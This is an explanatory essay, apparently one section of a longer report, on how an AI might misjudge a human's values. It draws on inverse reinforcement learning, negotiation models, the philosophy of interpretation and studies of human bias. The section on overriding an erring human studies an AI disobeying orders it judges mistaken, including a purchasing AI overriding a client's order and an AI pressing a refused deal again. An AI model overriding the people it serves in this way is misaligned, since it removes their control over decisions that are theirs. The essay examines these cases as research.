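The rapport results conflict too. In 2025, people telling the story in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 35 points higher, on a 500-point scale, than those in mixed chains. Ratings in autistic chains were about as low as those in mixed chains, though they should have been higher if rapport depended on matching.

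Crompton and colleagues suggest that the larger sample varied more in age, gender and ethnicity, which may have hidden an effect of autism. The autistic participants were also younger than those in the 2020 study and may have worked harder to fit in.

The small size of the first study could be another reason. It had only nine chains, so three of each kind, according to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which reanalysed its videos. People can pass on only what they have heard, so one poor retelling lowers every later score in the chain. Unlike the 2025 analysis, the original used a standard regression that did not allow for this. The larger study therefore deserves more weight.

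Neither study tested whether people could infer what someone else wants, and retelling a story may need little insight into the listener. Research on reading other people's expressions and movements comes closer to testing this, but its results are mixed. *Do you feel me?* describes a study in which non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones. Autistic people were equally poor at recognising the autistic expressions, so being autistic did not help them. However, Crompton and colleagues cite research in which autistic and non-autistic people were each better at predicting their own group's actions.

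### Power, knowledge and "lesser minds"

An AI might misjudge humans because it considers itself superior, and some experiments suggest that people do something similar. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked participants to draw a capital E on their foreheads. Participants could draw it so that someone facing them could read it, or draw it from their own point of view, which made it backwards to everyone else. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* reports that powerful participants were less likely to draw the E for someone else to read.

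The finding that power reduces perspective-taking is weaker than its fame suggests. Ebersole and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated one of Galinsky's experiments on power and perspective-taking across 20 university participant pools and did not find the effect. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* also notes that perspective-taking isn't itself a measure of accuracy. Researchers often make participants feel powerful by asking them to remember an event involving power. Some participants may think hard about the people and circumstances involved, which could itself prepare them to take another person's perspective.

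A difference in knowledge is closer to a capability gap than a difference in power is, since a manager can have power over an employee who reasons better. There is also better evidence that a difference in knowledge distorts predictions. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber found that well-informed people can't fully set aside their extra information when predicting what a less-informed person would think, even when it would pay them to. Economists often assume that people can do this. Market trading reduced the bias, which the paper calls the "curse of knowledge", by about half.

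A seller who knows that a machine rarely breaks down might overestimate what an uninformed buyer will pay, and take the buyer's low offer as a sign of indifference. An AI that knows much more than its human partner has more information to set aside. It might do this better than a person can, for example by giving a separate prediction program only what its partner knows, but it would still have to work out what that is.

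People also tend to underestimate how rich other people's mental lives are. Waytz, Schroeder and Epley (2014) call this the "lesser minds problem". People experience their own thoughts and feelings directly but have to infer everyone else's, so other minds can seem simpler than their own. In later experiments, Schroeder and Epley (2020) found that this affects judgments of what others value. Participants thought other people cared less than they did about psychological needs, such as meaning and autonomy, relative to physical needs, such as food and sleep. The difference was larger for groups that people often dehumanise, such as drug addicts.

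A negotiator with this bias might offer a buyer money without considering that the buyer wants to be treated with respect. The error comes from treating a person's apparent simplicity as evidence about what they want, not from being more capable. An AI may not have privileged access to its own thoughts the way people do, so it might not have the same bias, but it could learn the bias from human writing.

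How someone is described may affect how much thought others give to their mind. In *Anti-social learning*, participants read about characters who were more or less paranoid and then inferred their beliefs. They relied more on what they knew about a character's paranoia when the introduction contained many words for thoughts and feelings than when it contained none. This is weak evidence, because the overall test across all three versions of the introduction was not significant.

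### Measuring what animals want

Humans can't ask a mink what it wants, and imagining life as a mink is not a very reliable way to find out. Animal scientists let animals choose between options and make them work for what they choose. A choice alone shows only which option an animal prefers, and the animal may care little about either. An animal that keeps working for something as the required effort increases probably wants it a lot. Scientists can compare this effort with how hard the animal will work for food.

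The zoologist Marian Stamp Dawkins helped develop this method with hens. In *Battery Hens Name Their Price* (1983), she applied the economic theory of consumer demand, which describes how much less of something people buy as its price rises. For a hen, the "price" might be the effort of reaching a place to scratch and dust-bathe, or the food it gives up to go there.

Georgia Mason and colleagues used the method with farmed mink, and *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 review, describes the results. The mink had to push weighted doors to reach resources such as open water, platforms and toys. As the doors became heavier, the mink visited less often but stayed longer each time. An observer who only counted visits could misread this, so even an observer who doesn't share an animal's thoughts needs some idea of how it plans. For example, an animal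 that goes from 20 visits of 3 minutes to 6 visits of 10 minutes makes 70% fewer visits but spends the same total time with the resource.

The researchers also blocked access to each resource and measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, in the mink's urine. Cortisol rose about 50% when the mink had no food and about 34% when they had no open water, a difference that was not statistically significant. It did not rise when they lost access to platforms or toys. Together, the two methods suggest that open water matters much more to mink than the other resources do.

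Physical activity could explain part of the hormone result, because cortisol rose more in animals that moved more. Giving animals what they work for also doesn't always improve every aspect of their welfare. *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* reports that some additions to mink cages reduced fur-chewing but not repetitive pacing, and that others increased repetitive movement.

Still, these experiments show that an observer can measure another creature's priorities without sharing its thoughts or language. The mink don't have to understand the experiment or reason well about it. An AI could similarly change the price of early delivery and observe what a buyer chooses to learn how much the buyer cares about it. The AI would then have the relative weights it needs to find a good trade, without having to imagine being the buyer.

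However, the scientists chose what to put behind the doors, so they could learn only how much a mink wanted the things they had thought to offer, such as open water. An AI that varies only the price and delivery date would likewise never learn that the buyer is worried about the noise.

The scientists also shared some biology with the animals. Humans and mink both need food and produce cortisol under stress, so the researchers could use food as a benchmark for the mink's effort and had some idea of what the hormone indicated. An AI would not share this biology, although it could learn the same facts from human science.

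These tests are also harder to run in a negotiation. Scientists can offer an animal the same choice many times, but a buyer may walk away after a few offers. Unlike a mink that wants to swim, a buyer who realises that the seller is testing how much they value early delivery has good reason to pretend not to care.

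## Inferring values from the choices of someone who makes mistakes

Some of the offers a buyer makes or accepts will be mistakes, so an AI inferring the buyer's weights has to decide how far to trust each one.

Computer scientists study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring what an agent values from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a score for every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, while the inverse problem is to find a reward function that would explain the behaviour. In the machine sale, the reward function is the buyer's utility for each deal, so finding it means finding the weights.

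The search needs an assumption about how values lead to choices. If we assume that buyers always choose what is best for them, each choice rules out every set of weights under which another option was better, and a single mistake could rule out the true weights. Most researchers therefore assume that people choose better options more often, but not always.

### The Boltzmann rule

The usual way to write this assumption is the Boltzmann rule:

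P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × utility of that choice)

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably a person picks what they value more. At β = 0 they are equally likely to pick any option, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the one they value most. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes this as the field's most popular model of random choice.

When there are only two options, the rule depends on the gap between their utilities:

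P(better option) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. At β = 0.5, a person picks the better option 62% of the time when the two options differ in value by one unit, and 88% when they differ by four.

The rule multiplies β by utility, so doubling one and halving the other doesn't change any prediction. This means choices alone can't distinguish a buyer who cares a lot and chooses carelessly from one who cares a little and chooses carefully. That doesn't matter much for finding a trade, because the AI needs only the ratio of the buyer's weight on the date to their weight on price, which rescaling doesn't change.

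### How much one choice is worth

Suppose the buyer is the date type, with weights of 30 on price and 70 on the date, but the AI gives this only a 0.30 probability. It thinks the buyer is more likely to be the price type, with the weights reversed. The AI shows the buyer two packages. Package A has the early date at the seller's price, worth 70 to the date type and 30 to the price type. Package B has the low price and the late date, worth 30 to the date type and 70 to the price type. If 40 points count as one unit of utility, A is better by one unit for the date type, and B is better by the same amount for the price type.

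When the buyer picks A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the date type by the chance that the date type would pick A, divided by the chance that the price type would. Under the Boltzmann rule, this ratio is exp(β). The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If β = 4, the choice multiplies them by 54.6 and raises the probability of the date type from 0.30 to 0.96. If β = 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.65 and raises the probability to 0.41.

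| β | Chance of picking the preferred package | Probability of date type after one A | After one B instead | Choices of A in a row to reach 0.95 | Average number of choices to reach 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 8 | 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | never | never |

The last column assumes that the buyer really errs as often as β implies. At β = 0.5, the AI needs A to lead B by eight choices. The buyer picks A 62% of the time and B 38% of the time, so the lead grows by an average of about 0.245 per choice and takes about 33 choices to reach eight. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) reports that a typical negotiation has only about 5 to 30 moves. An AI with such a low opinion of the buyer's judgment could therefore finish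 the negotiation still relying largely on its prior. The less competent the AI thinks the human is, the longer it relies on that prior, including any error that came from projection.

The AI doesn't have to be 95% sure before it acts, though. With one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the trade was better than the halfway deal once the probability of the date type was above one third. At β = 0.5, a single choice of A raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.41, which is enough. A low β does more harm when the prior is further from the truth. With a prior of 0.05, the AI would need to see five choices of A in a row at β = 0.5 to prefer the trade, but still only one at β = 4.

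A low β is right for a buyer who chooses almost at random, but it does harm when it underestimates the buyer. If the buyer's β is 4 and the AI assumes 0.5, the AI needs at least eight choices to learn what it could have learned from one. Those eight choices should also raise its estimate of β, because a buyer with β = 4 has an 86% chance of picking the same package eight times in a row, while a buyer with β = 0.5 has about a 2% chance. The AI can learn from this consistency only if it treats β as unknown instead of fixing it at 0.5.

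The opposite mistake is to set β too high. Suppose the AI assumes β is 4 when the buyer's β is really 0.5. The buyer's first choice has a 38% chance of being a slip, which would cut the AI's probability for the date type from 0.30 to less than 0.01. After three choices, slips have a 32% chance of outnumbering good choices, which would leave the AI more than 99% sure that the buyer cares most about price. Mistaking slips for values, it would then offer price cuts to someone who wants the machine early.

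If the buyer's slips are random, the AI recovers from either mistake after enough choices, because A's lead keeps growing. Errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out. If the buyer keeps pushing on price because they think that is how people haggle, each further choice makes the AI more confident in the wrong weights, whatever positive β it assumes.

### Reading offers during a negotiation

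Real buyers mostly make offers instead of choosing between two packages. Hindriks and Tykhonov built a model that learns from these offers within a single negotiation. Their program starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and turns the ranks into weights, so with two issues the weights are one third and two thirds. It also gives each issue a simple shape: more is better, less is better, or some value in the middle is best. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways, before counting the possible shapes.

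The program then needs to know how likely each offer is under each hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that negotiators start by asking for their ideal deal and gradually concede. In their version, an opponent's offer should be worth 0.95 to the opponent in round 1, 0.90 in round 2 and so on, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hypotheses that put the offer's value close to this target gain probability, and those that put it far away lose probability:

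P(offer | hypothesis) is proportional to exp(−(target − value of offer under the hypothesis)² ÷ 2σ²)

σ sets how far the program expects the opponent's offers to stray from the schedule. A small σ works like a high β, because it lets each offer change the program's beliefs a lot.

For example, suppose that the target in round 4 is 0.80, and the buyer asks for the earliest date and gives up 60% of the price range. This offer is worth 0.80 to a buyer who puts two thirds of the weight on the date, and 0.60 to one who puts two thirds on price. If the program gave the date type a probability of 0.30 before the offer, it raises that to 0.76 when σ = 0.1, but only to 0.33 when σ = 0.4.

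Now suppose the same buyer bargains hard on price out of habit, keeping 80% of the price range but only half of the date range. That offer is worth 0.60 to the date type and 0.70 to the price type. Both values fall short of the 0.80 target, but the price type's value is closer. With σ = 0.1, the probability of the date type falls from 0.30 to 0.09, so the clumsy offer makes the program's estimate less accurate. With σ = 0.4, it falls only to 0.28.

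The concession schedule is a strong assumption about how a human negotiates. If someone repeats one demand for ten rounds and then gives way all at once, the value of their offers doesn't change with the round as the schedule assumes. The program can allow for this with a larger σ, but it then learns more slowly from everyone.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to use what the other side says as well as what it offers. A language model turns each remark into a simple statement, such as "this party cares about issue X". For each hypothesis, the program sets the chance of hearing that statement equal to the weight the hypothesis puts on the issue. Suppose the date type puts two thirds of its weight on the date and the price type puts one third. If the buyer says the date matters, the odds that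 the buyer is the date type double, and the AI's probability for that type rises from 0.30 to 0.46. The program multiplies the evidence from words and offers, which assumes that the two are independent given the hypothesis.

Konishi and colleagues tested this with six language-model parties negotiating over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six. Over 500 runs per method, the parties reached full agreement 62% of the time when all of them modelled the others from words and offers, 56% when all used offers alone, and 37% when none made explicit estimates. When only the leading party modelled the others, which is closer to the case of one AI trying to work out a human's values, adding words made almost no difference (46% against 45%).

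Adding words lowered the average squared error in the estimated scores from 189 to 159, but while the estimate for the environmental group improved a lot, the one for the mayor got worse. The method also assumes that people broadly tell the truth about what they want. Konishi and colleagues suggest giving less weight to statements that don't fit a party's offers, but when a human makes mistakes, the offer could be the mistake rather than the statement.

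Some successful programs use much simpler methods. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that estimates an opponent's preferences by counting how often each option appears in its offers. The agent came second in a 2022 competition between negotiating programs, 0.001 utility points behind the winner. It models the opponent's bidding style separately, using records of their earlier negotiations. This helps when there are few moves to learn from, because an opponent's style may stay the same when the subject of the negotiation changes. But the agent's opponents were programs, so the result doesn't show that counting would work with a human who makes mistakes.

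### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

All of these methods assume something about how people err. It would be better to learn this from behaviour too, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone is not enough. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns what the person wants into actions and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function could produce those actions if paired with the right planner.

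The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply ignore the reward function and output the behaviour. Suppose a buyer always chooses the early date. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

- The buyer wants the early date and chooses well.
- The buyer wants the late date and always picks the option they like least.
- The buyer has no preference and follows a fixed habit.

More observation doesn't help the observer choose between the explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and the explanations still fit equally well.

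Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't solve the problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "fixed habit" explanation needs only a few more lines than that program, so it is always close to the simplest available.

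Reversing an explanation of someone's choices also adds almost nothing to its length. If a program describes a person who wants something and pursues it with certain biases, adding two minus signs makes it describe someone who wants the exact opposite and gets everything backwards. We therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite by choosing the simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to include, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. They offer the claim about complexity as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. If human behaviour really does come from wants and biases of that kind,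 a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one that generates it. Similar reasoning would imply that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which many would doubt. The problem of reversed values remains even if the conjecture is false.

The modest assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want is enough to rule out the reversed values. In the Boltzmann rule, this means requiring β to be positive. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data, because changing the sign of both β and every utility leaves their product, and so the predicted choices, the same.

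Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and they hope that a few minimal ones and plenty of data will let an observer infer the rest. As they point out, people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Humans may get them partly from being alike, but an AI would have to get them from its designers or from what people have written and said about each other.

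The theorem doesn't stop an AI from predicting the buyer's behaviour, since all the competing explanations predict the same behaviour. An AI may not need to choose between these explanations if it only has to predict which offers the buyer will accept, but it does if it has to judge whether a deal is good for the buyer. The AI could explain the contract and see whether the buyer changes their mind. Most people would treat the informed choice as the better guide to the buyer's values, much as Harsanyi did when he separated true preferences from manifest ones. That preference for the informed choice is another normative assumption, because the buyer's choices before and after the explanation don't determine which to trust.

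### What mistakes can reveal

If an AI does know how someone errs, it can use their errors to learn how much they prefer one option to another. A perfectly rational buyer always picks the better of two packages, whether it is better by 5 points or by 50. A buyer who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β picks it more often when the gap is larger, so an AI that sees enough choices can estimate the gap. At β = 0.5, a buyer who picks the better package 62% of the time values it about one point more than the other, and one who picks it 88% of the time values it about four points more. This would help an AI estimate weights as well as rankings.

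Chan and colleagues studied the effect with simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's values well enough to check the answers. They modelled eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over chance. They gave a program the kind and degree of a simulated person's irrationality, and it estimated that person's values from up to 30 actions. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality made the estimates more accurate than they were for a perfectly rational person.

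In a driving simulation, an observer learned more about a driver's values when the driver planned less far ahead. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing. A short-sighted driver swings off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and merges normally if they care less. There were four possible settings of the driver's values, and the observer typically gave the true one a probability of 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver had the longest planning horizon, and 50% when the driver had the shortest.

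These gains depend on modelling the person's mistakes correctly. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed that a systematically biased person made only random Boltzmann errors, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because they never consider a larger one further away, and the observer concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more to them. Similarly, a buyer may choose a cheap machine without thinking about ten years of repairs, and an AI may conclude that the buyer doesn't mind paying for repairs.

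The model of the person's errors doesn't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. It also helped to model a short-sighted person as short-sighted, even when the form of short-sightedness was slightly wrong. For an AI facing a much weaker reasoner, this suggests that knowing *how* people go wrong is more useful than knowing precisely how often they do. That knowledge could come from models trained on records of human decisions.

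### How wrong the model of the human can be

How much harm a slightly wrong model of a person can do depends on what else is true of that person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices, even a very small error in the AI's model can be serious. However small the allowed error, there is some possible human who fits within that margin and whose values the AI gets badly wrong.

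The proof constructs a human who has a quirk in exactly the actions the AI has observed. Suppose only buyers who don't care about price ever offer exactly $41,317. An AI that doesn't know this treats the offer as ordinary and fails to infer that the buyer doesn't care about price. Its model is almost perfect, since it is wrong about only one price in thousands, but that is the price the buyer offered. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to be like this.

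They also prove a more encouraging result for people whose choices respond smoothly to their values. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate more should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition:

average squared error about values ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in predicting choices

The prediction error is a KL divergence, and c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on their values. If the AI halves its prediction error, the upper limit on its error about the person's values also halves.

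This guarantee becomes weaker for a person who chooses nearly at random. For Boltzmann choosers with β close to 0, halving β cuts c to about a quarter of its value, because people with quite different values then behave almost identically. The guarantee disappears if the AI treats something the person does as impossible, since the KL divergence is then infinite. An AI that assumes perfect rationality therefore loses the guarantee as soon as the person makes a mistake.

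Hong and colleagues checked the pattern in simulations and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an AI that assumed near-perfect play could misjudge where they were trying to land. Estimates of a player's goal improved steadily as the researchers made the model of the player more realistic, and small errors in that model didn't cause large errors in the estimates.

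This is good evidence that better models of human error help, but the test was easy. The AI had to infer a single number, the position of the pad, from a program that imitated the ten players' combined behaviour. The proof also assumes that enough data from a correctly modelled person would identify their values uniquely. It therefore doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an observer can't know from behaviour alone that it has the correct model.

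### Overriding an erring human

An AI that has inferred what a person wants may act on that inference instead of on what the person asks for. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies when this helps. In its model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders and sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know the human's values. It learns about them from the orders, and it can disobey.

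If the robot's model of the human is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the human wants is never worse on average than obeying, and is better if the human sometimes errs. The more the human errs, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. But each order is also weaker evidence of what the human wants, so the robot takes longer to learn this and may at first gain less by disobeying a very unreliable human than a fairly reliable one.

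The benefits are less certain when the robot's model of the human is wrong. If the robot misjudges how reliable the human is, it may give its prior too much or too little weight, as in the machine sale. Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot avoids this problem by ignoring its prior and acting on whichever values best fit the human's orders. A wrong β makes this robot misjudge how strongly the human feels about everything, but not which action is best. This works only if the human's errors follow the Boltzmann rule.

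Leaving out something the human cares about is more dangerous than including something irrelevant. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. It disobeyed too often because orders that served the missing features looked like mistakes. For example, a purchasing AI that doesn't know its client hates noise might override an order for a quiet, expensive machine and buy a loud, cheap one. Irrelevant features did much less harm, since the robot could learn to ignore them.

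This result applies most directly to an AI that acts for the human. An AI that negotiates against the human has its own interests, and it could benefit from deciding that the human's refusal was a mistake and pressing for the same deal again.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for the robot to notice that it is missing a feature. The simpler robot should nearly always agree with the first order, because some set of values usually makes that order the best choice. The robot can obey the first ten orders and check how often some set of values would justify them. If many of the orders look wrong under every set of values, the robot should suspect that its list of features is incomplete and keep obeying. In a negotiation, the same check would give an AI a reason to look for an issue it has missed before concluding that the buyer can't reason.

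## Values stated in concepts the other side may not share

An AI could have a complete record of someone's choices, know exactly how they make mistakes, and still misjudge what they want from a new kind of deal. This is because people value things as they understand them, and an AI may understand the same things differently.

Suppose a developer needs a homeowner's consent to change an approved building plan, and the homeowner wants the neighbourhood to stay "the same". An AI negotiating for the developer forecasts the street in ten years and finds that "the same" could mean how the street looks, who lives there or how quiet it is. It scores each deal out of 100 by how much of today's street would remain.

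| Deal | Looks the same | Same households | As quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: the approved plan goes ahead | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep every façade and sell the houses as second homes | 95 | 30 | 90 |
| Build flats on the car park, reserved for current residents | 60 | 80 | 35 |
| Build the same flats without parking | 60 | 70 | 55 |

Selling second homes is the best deal by far if the homeowner cares about looks or quiet, but worse than no deal if they care about their neighbours. The flats with parking are better than no deal if they care about looks or neighbours, but not if they care about quiet. Only the flats without parking beat no deal on all three readings, so an AI that can't tell which reading is right could safely offer those, as long as the right one is among the three. It may not be, because the homeowner might instead mean a street where their children could afford to live.

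The homeowner's past choices may not show the AI what they value. If every project they have opposed would have changed the buildings, the residents and the noise together, the AI can't tell from their objections which of the three they care about. The homeowner may never have distinguished between them either, because old houses, old neighbours and quiet evenings have always gone together. If the AI asks, they may form part of their answer only while giving it.

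The homeowner might even agree to the second homes because they assume that houses that look the same will have the same people in them. The AI could then mistake their signature, which reflects that assumption, for evidence that they care only about looks.

### Values about things nobody observes directly

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth gives a general account of this difficulty. People's models of the world consist mostly of *latent variables*, things they infer instead of observing directly. We see light and hear sound, and from these we infer trees, cars and other people's moods. Wentworth imagines an ideal reasoner who chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

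E[u(X) | a]

A person's values are about variables in their own model of the world, most of which are latent, meaning not directly observed. The person wants these variables to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. But the variables may have no clear meaning outside that person's model. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in someone else's model, corresponds to these variables, and to say what "corresponds" means.

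Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a concept that a person values. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and the homeowner might want to protect a close-knit community that broke up years ago without their noticing. Other concepts are easier to match. Trees have enough in common that studying one helps predict others, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise what "tree" refers to.

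An AI might try to avoid the problem by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank these. Wentworth points out that people could easily miss a genocide that the pictures barely show. They would rank such a world low, but only if they saw evidence like mass graves on the news, and the AI might conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but they would have to predict the consequences themselves. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's.

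The problem would remain even if people reasoned perfectly. Their choices would still depend on what they believe about the world, so those choices wouldn't show how they would value things they are wrong about. The choices also wouldn't show how much people care about strangers their choices never affect.

Wentworth describes a dilemma for the AI. If it uses the human's model of the world, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the human's values may not be defined in that model. An AI could keep both models, using its own to forecast what a deal will do and the human's to judge the result. It would then need a way to translate between them.

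### Translating a goal into a better model

The same problem arises when a single agent improves its own model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that uses only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, which would leave its goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, after "ontology", the set of things that exist according to a model.

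He proposes finding a translation φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then value each new state as much as it valued the matching old state. A second translation, φ⁻¹, goes the other way. If T₀ and T₁ are the two models' predictions of what an action does, good translations satisfy

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀φ and T₀ ≈ φT₁φ⁻¹

Translating a state into the other model, predicting there, and translating back should give about the same answer as predicting directly in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations.

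De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The third column below gives the agent's values under the best translation his program found. The last column applies the same translation to an agent that wanted to stand in the second place.

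| Place in the new model | Match in the old model | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is there. Goals about the middle of the corridor are harder. The translation gives the new middle place half the value of the second place because the old model doesn't determine whether the new place counts. Similarly, the AI treats a street that keeps its façades but loses its residents as a separate case, which could match either "the same" or "changed" in the homeowner's model.

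De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for an agent that starts from the four-place model, where every place comes back as itself at least 85% of the time, but less so in the other direction, where the new middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time. An AI that describes its forecasts in a human's simpler terms could similarly lose a distinction the human would care about if they knew of it.

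De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also needs both models written out in full, but a negotiator has to guess the other side's model from what they say and do. However, an AI that talks with the homeowner can also learn from their words, while De Blanc's method deliberately ignores what the states are called.

### Agreement as a condition of understanding

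The philosopher Donald Davidson studied how someone could interpret a speaker without already knowing their language or beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that the sentences a person accepts as true depend on both what the words mean to them and what they believe. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is broadly consistent and mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in their position. If a rabbit runs past and the speaker shouts "Gavagai!", the interpreter can guess that the word has something to do with rabbits.

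Suppose the homeowner says, "This street has been the same for forty years," but the AI has records showing that most of the houses have changed hands. The sentence is false if "the same" refers to the residents but true if it refers to the buildings, so the principle of charity favours the second reading. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine similarly advised that when a statement seems startlingly false, the speaker is probably using words differently (quoted in Lander University's notes on the principle).

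Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead. It assumes that a speaker's beliefs and wants are connected to each other and to the world much as the interpreter's are, so the interpreter should attribute to the speaker what the interpreter would believe and want in the speaker's circumstances. The homeowner may know only three neighbouring families, who have all been there for forty years, and reasonably conclude that few people have moved. In that case, "the same" could mean the residents after all, and the homeowner would be making an understandable mistake. An AI that relied on a crude version of charity would offer the second homes, which this homeowner would hate.

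The two principles are closer than this example suggests. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson also allows an interpreter to attribute false beliefs to a speaker when what the interpreter knows about the speaker makes this reasonable. Both principles involve some projection, since the interpreter has to work out what they themselves would think in the speaker's place. An AI that knows far more than the homeowner could therefore be affected by the curse of knowledge under either principle.

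Davidson's argument gives some reason for optimism. If he is right, an AI that can interpret humans at all must already agree with them about a great deal. He also sees no essential difference between interpreting a foreigner and a neighbour, except that we usually know more about the neighbour. The argument limits how irrational an AI can take a human to be, because an AI that treats someone as completely inconsistent can't find any meaning in their words.

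But two sides can agree broadly and still disagree about the particular concept a deal depends on. Charity works best for statements about things that both sides can see, like the rabbit. There are many more ways to explain a statement about whether a neighbourhood is "the same". Davidson accepts that several interpretations may fit all the evidence equally well, and compares choosing between them to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The choice is harmless when the interpretations are equivalent, but the homeowner's possible meanings seem equivalent only until the neighbours leave, which may be years after the contract is signed.

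### Dennett's Martians

Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, considered observers who are far more capable than humans but don't see humans as having beliefs or wants. In *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), he credits Robert Nozick with imagining Martians to whom humans are as simple as thermostats. The Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles.

Dennett argues that such Martians could still miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see what these movements have in common, they miss a pattern that people easily describe in terms of what the broker wants and believes.

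He then imagines a prediction contest. A human overhears Mrs Gardner on the phone asking someone who is coming home early with the boss to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every event on the way, including the braking that prevents a crash five miles from the house. The human's success would seem miraculous to the Martian.

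A Martian negotiator could get the homeowner to sign by prediction alone. But to know whether the deal gave the homeowner what they wanted, it would have to recognise that complaining, sighing at the window and moving away can all be signs of disappointment.

Dennett points out that his own story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and desires. He concludes that the Martians might fail to apply the concepts of belief and desire to us, but that they must have them, since beings who theorise and communicate have to apply them to themselves. Similarly, an AI that makes someone an offer has to treat them as able to understand the offer and want what is in it.

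Language models are also much more like the human in the contest than the Martian. They learn from text, which is full of what people want, believe and plan but contains almost nothing about the movements of individual particles. A model can better predict what happens after Mrs Gardner's call if it keeps track of who wants what. Failing to recognize beliefs and desires, as the Martians do, is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for an AI trained on human writing.

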